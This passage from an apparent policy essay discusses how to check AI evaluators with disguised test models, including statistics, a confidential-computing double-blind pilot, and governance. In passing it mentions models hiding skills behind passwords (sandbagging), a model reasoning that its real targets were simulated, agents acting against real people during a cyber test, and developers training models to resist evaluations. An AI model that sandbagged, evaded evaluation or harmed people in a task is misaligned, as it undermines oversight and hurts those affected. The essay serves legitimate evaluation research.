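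Clinical organisers sometimes resend an old sample under a new code, and a developer could do the same with a model. The developer wouldn't need to train a model specially for the test, but the test would only compare the evaluator's new report with its earlier one. An evaluator that missed a dangerous ability both times would pass, while one that had improved its methods might get a different answer and appear to fail.

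Chance also makes the results differ. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly on any attempt, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of five percentage points, so a gap of nearly ten points could be chance. The evaluator might also recognise the model by comparing its answers with those on file. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions emerging "fingerprinting" techniques that may detect a change in a model's weights through ordinary questions. Similar techniques could reveal that the weights had not changed.

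**Known transcripts.** Much of an evaluator's work is grading what a model wrote or did. UK AISI uses language models to grade open-ended answers against experts' scoring guides, and calibrates these automatic graders against human experts. Somebody could mix in transcripts whose correct grade is certain, such as one in which an agent opens a file that its instructions told it to leave alone. If the graders marked 500 of these without an error, their error rate on similar material would probably be below 0.6%.

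The right grade has to follow from the evaluator's own written rules. In one set of grading instructions, Sheshadri and colleagues tell the grader to choose the lower score when in doubt, so an organiser using those rules should not count the lower score on a doubtful transcript as a miss. Graders might recognise a test transcript by its odd formatting or a model name that doesn't belong in the batch, so the organiser could take real transcripts and change only the crucial passage. Accurate grading doesn't help, however, if the evaluator never gets the model to show the behaviour.

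An evaluator can also test its investigator agent blind without deceiving any person. If the agent starts each run with only the information in its instructions, staff can leave out the fact that the model is a test. They would need to keep everything else the same, because *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor draws out of a model can depend on the context it receives. Staff could repeat such a test hundreds of times, but the agent might still identify the test model from its answers.

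**A surprise re-run** of an evaluator's past assessments rules out special handling, as rechecking patients' samples does, provided that the organiser chooses the assessments at random after the evaluator has filed its reports. If an evaluator cuts corners on four of its 15 assessments in a year and a second team re-runs three, there is a 64% chance that the three include at least one of the four.

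Re-runs are difficult, however. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a replication may need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get. Charnock and colleagues add that the developer has to keep the same version available after newer ones replace it.

The organiser of a re-run does not know the right answer, but this matters less when testing AI models than when testing blood samples. If the second team finds that a model can break into a certain kind of system, it can show the first team the model doing so. That settles the question, unless the second team gave the model help that no realistic attacker would have. If neither team finds such an ability, both may have missed it.

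**An open test with logs** is the easiest design to start with, because it requires no deception. The evaluator would register its questions, measures and pass criteria in advance, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits generally, and later hand over records of its hours and methods. It could exaggerate how much work it does on real models, but the servers that host those models can log its queries. If developers agreed to share the totals, the organiser could check the evaluator's figures against them. Like a laboratory's records, the logs would still miss some kinds of extra care.

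### How many blind tests it would take

If an evaluator fails each test with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ tests is $1-(1-q)^n$. In the blood lead study, 17.7% of blind results were unacceptable. With $q = 0.177$, it takes 16 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

One failure in 16 tests would still not show special handling. The same laboratories got 4.5% of their open samples wrong, and an evaluator with that error rate has a 52% chance of failing at least one test in 16. An organiser would need about 88 open tests and 88 blind ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4.5% and 17.7%.

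An outsider can learn little from a run of successes unless it is long. If all $n$ results are right, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$.

| Blind tests, all passed | Failure rates ruled out | Time needed at two tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Above 78% | 1 year |
| 5 | Above 45% | 2½ years |
| 16 | Above 17% | 8 years |
| 59 | Above 5% | About 30 years |

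National institutes assess too few models to go much faster. MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* gives a figure consistent with the later total of over 30 models in about two years in UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. If blind tests made up 5% of 16 models a year, Houston's target share, the institute would get fewer than one a year and need 20 years to complete 16. Four test models a year would cut that to four years but add a quarter to the institute's workload. By then, it would have replaced many of its methods and probably much of its staff, so the early results would be out of date.

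An organiser could implant several behaviours in each test model. Four models with four behaviours each give 16 chances to fail, but a team that rushes its assessment of one model may miss all four behaviours in that model. If results within a model have a correlation of 0.5, the 16 chances are equivalent to only about $16/(1+3\times0.5) = 6.4$ independent tests. A model with four unrelated quirks would also look suspicious.

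If ten institutes each took two blind tests a year and pooled their results, they would have 20 results a year. With as many open tests, that would be enough to detect a gap like the one for blood lead in four or five years. Governments would then know whether special handling was common, but not which institutes were doing it.

Very weak evaluators can be caught with fewer tests. The best tool in the AuditBench study missed the implanted behaviour in 42% of runs, and an evaluator with that miss rate has a 95% chance of failing at least once in six tests. A few blind tests a year can therefore expose a bad evaluator, but passing them is not enough to certify that an evaluator is good.

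### Google DeepMind's "double-blind" pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model. The pilot addressed a different problem from testing an evaluator blind. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the model to a student who must not see the exam questions in advance, whereas in a proficiency test the evaluator is the one being examined.

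Two evaluators tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and that Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses.

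Both sides put their secrets into a secure enclave, a sealed environment on a computer in Google's cloud. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the cloud company cannot read it. The chip also signs a hash, a short code that identifies the software running inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run the evaluation, and one of them starts the enclave.
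2. Both check the signed hash to make sure that the enclave is running the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the prompts and the code that analyses the answers.
4. Each reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages, provided that the software confirms that those passages use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
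5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the evaluation and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Google could not rewrite all its code with open functions in the time available, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. AVERI therefore still had to partly trust the company from which it was hiding its prompts. The pilot was still a clear improvement on typing secret questions into the developer's ordinary service. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK institute, used only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset.

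None of this keeps an evaluator from knowing that it is being tested. In the pilot, AVERI and the Singapore institute knew which model they had, who had made it and why they were examining it. If Google had wanted to check their work with a test model, it would still have needed a cover story.

The enclave could make such a cover story easier to maintain. An evaluator that cannot see the weights cannot compare them with those of a public model. Both sides check the software before anyone uploads the weights, so that check would not reveal that the weights belonged to a test model. But evaluators have good reason to want to verify which model they are testing. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should verify that the system they assess matches the one in use, and suggest that developers could commit to a tamper-evident digital fingerprint of each system. An evaluator could then spot a substituted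 test model. To prevent this, the organiser of a blind test would have to get the developer to register a fingerprint for the test model too, and more reliable verification would require more people to join in the deception.

### Deceiving a government institute

A developer that sends an institute a disguised test model lies to a public body about a matter of national security, which could be illegal in some countries. It could also damage trust, because institutes rely on developers' descriptions of their models. If one developer lies, even for a good reason, staff may begin to doubt the others.

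Houston addressed this by telling analysts that some cases are blind tests, but not which ones. An institute's director could similarly agree to receive up to two test models a year, from any developer, without notice. That agreement would make the tests lawful in most places and less insulting to the staff. The tests would still take up staff time, and a test model could occupy the specialists for weeks just as a real one neared release.

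A finding could also spread before anyone withdrew it. The US agreements involve a taskforce from several agencies, so a report of a dangerous new ability might quickly reach people who had never heard of the test. At least one official outside the assessment team would have to know about the test model and have the power to stop the report. Staff would also need a rule to treat every model as real until the organiser told them otherwise in writing. Without that rule, they might mistake a real emergency for a test, much as Mythos 5 reasoned that its real targets were simulated.

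The need for consent is a harder problem between rival states. An international organiser that secretly worked with a country's developer to deceive that country's institute would look like a foreign intelligence service, so the government would have to approve the test. An official who knows about the test can then warn the institute. General consent reduces this risk, because the official need not know the date or the developer. But the developer knows both, and its government can press it to reveal them, so a rival would have little reason to believe that the test had stayed blind. Blind tests of whole assessments seem much more useful to a government checking its own institute, or to close allies, than to rivals.

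### The developer's conflict of interest

A developer that helps to test an evaluator has a conflict of interest, because the evaluator judges its products. The developer could make a friendly evaluator look good by suggesting a behaviour that is easy to detect, or discredit a strict one by suggesting a behaviour that is almost impossible to detect. It could also study the evaluator's queries to learn which methods work, then train its next model to withstand them.

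The organiser can reduce these risks by choosing the behaviour itself, using several developers and not sharing the results. An enclave like the one in Google's pilot could also hide the evaluator's questions from the developer. But there are few developers to choose from. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each of these companies has a commercial interest in what CAISI concludes.

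Developers can also stop cooperating where access is voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The institute has since published results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, so it does not seem to have lost access entirely. But an institute that relies on voluntary access might hesitate to let a developer help test it, since a public failure would give the developer an excuse to refuse access next time.

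A developer caught with a dangerous model could also claim that it had been a test all along. To prevent this, before each submission the organiser should require a sealed record containing a hash of the test model's weights and a description of the implanted behaviour. Without that record, the institute would treat the model as real, whatever the developer said afterwards.

### Real weapons ability or a harmless stand-in

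Governments most want to know whether an evaluator would detect an ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The most realistic test model would have such an ability, and somebody would have to store it, transport it and let people probe it. Evaluators have had trouble containing dangerous abilities in their ordinary work. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people during a test. The institute resumed most of its work around the end of September, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing its test design.

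One reply is that evaluators already handle such abilities whenever they assess a leading model. If a developer hides an existing ability behind a password and keeps the model on its own servers, the test adds little danger. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI can test models in classified environments, which would also suit a hazardous test model. The danger grows if the organiser makes copies for ten countries or adds a tendency to misuse the ability. A sensible rule would be never to put a real weapons ability and an implanted harmful tendency in the same test model.

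Rival governments are unlikely to send each other even the ability alone, so an international test would need stand-ins. It would be better to hide a mild version of something evaluators already measure than to invent a subject, such as a fictional family of toxins. The evaluator's usual questions would miss an invented subject, and supplying new questions would reveal it. UK AISI, for example, already uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text on a target computer. A test model could hide its skill at the easier exercises behind a password, as in the sandbagging game.

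This would show whether the evaluator can uncover a hidden skill, but not whether its biologists can tell a workable recipe from a plausible wrong one, which may be the hardest part of a weapons assessment. UK AISI makes a similar point about its own harmless substitutes, which it says evaluators must validate carefully with experts. A country could validate stand-ins by giving its own institute both kinds of test model in a secure facility and comparing the miss rates. With a few models of each kind, only a large difference would be visible.

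### Who would test the evaluators

Most current proposals for overseeing evaluators concern private auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron and other accounting scandals. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. One inspection method they suggest is having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. They also want funders to measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Brundage works at AVERI, which would presumably be subject to such a body.

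Auditors can agree with each other and all be wrong, just as laboratories with the same faulty equipment can. An oversight body that already had inspectors and secure facilities could add test models at modest extra cost, which would give it some cases where it knew the answer. It would need several kinds of test, because evaluators do different work. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, fathomai describes some that try to break systems, some that bring in doctors or hiring managers, and others that build platforms for organisations to run their own tests. Brundage and colleagues' plan for separate endorsements in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity would fit well with using several kinds of test.

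Brundage and colleagues propose that several governments appoint and remove the body's board members, and that its funding come from varied sources, so that no single government controls it. The body still could not easily discipline a national institute, which answers to its own government.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could organise tests for national institutes, since it already runs joint exercises. Its members would be setting tests for themselves, but they could take turns building the test models, and the builder would sit out that round. This would work only among members, and China is not on UK AISI's list of them: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

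A scheme that included China would need either an organiser that both sides accepted or an exchange in which each side built test models for the other's institute. The builders would be tempted to implant behaviours that no evaluator could find. Each model should therefore come with a sealed demonstration that the implanted behaviour exists, and a neutral team should confirm before the round that an evaluator with the permitted access could find it.
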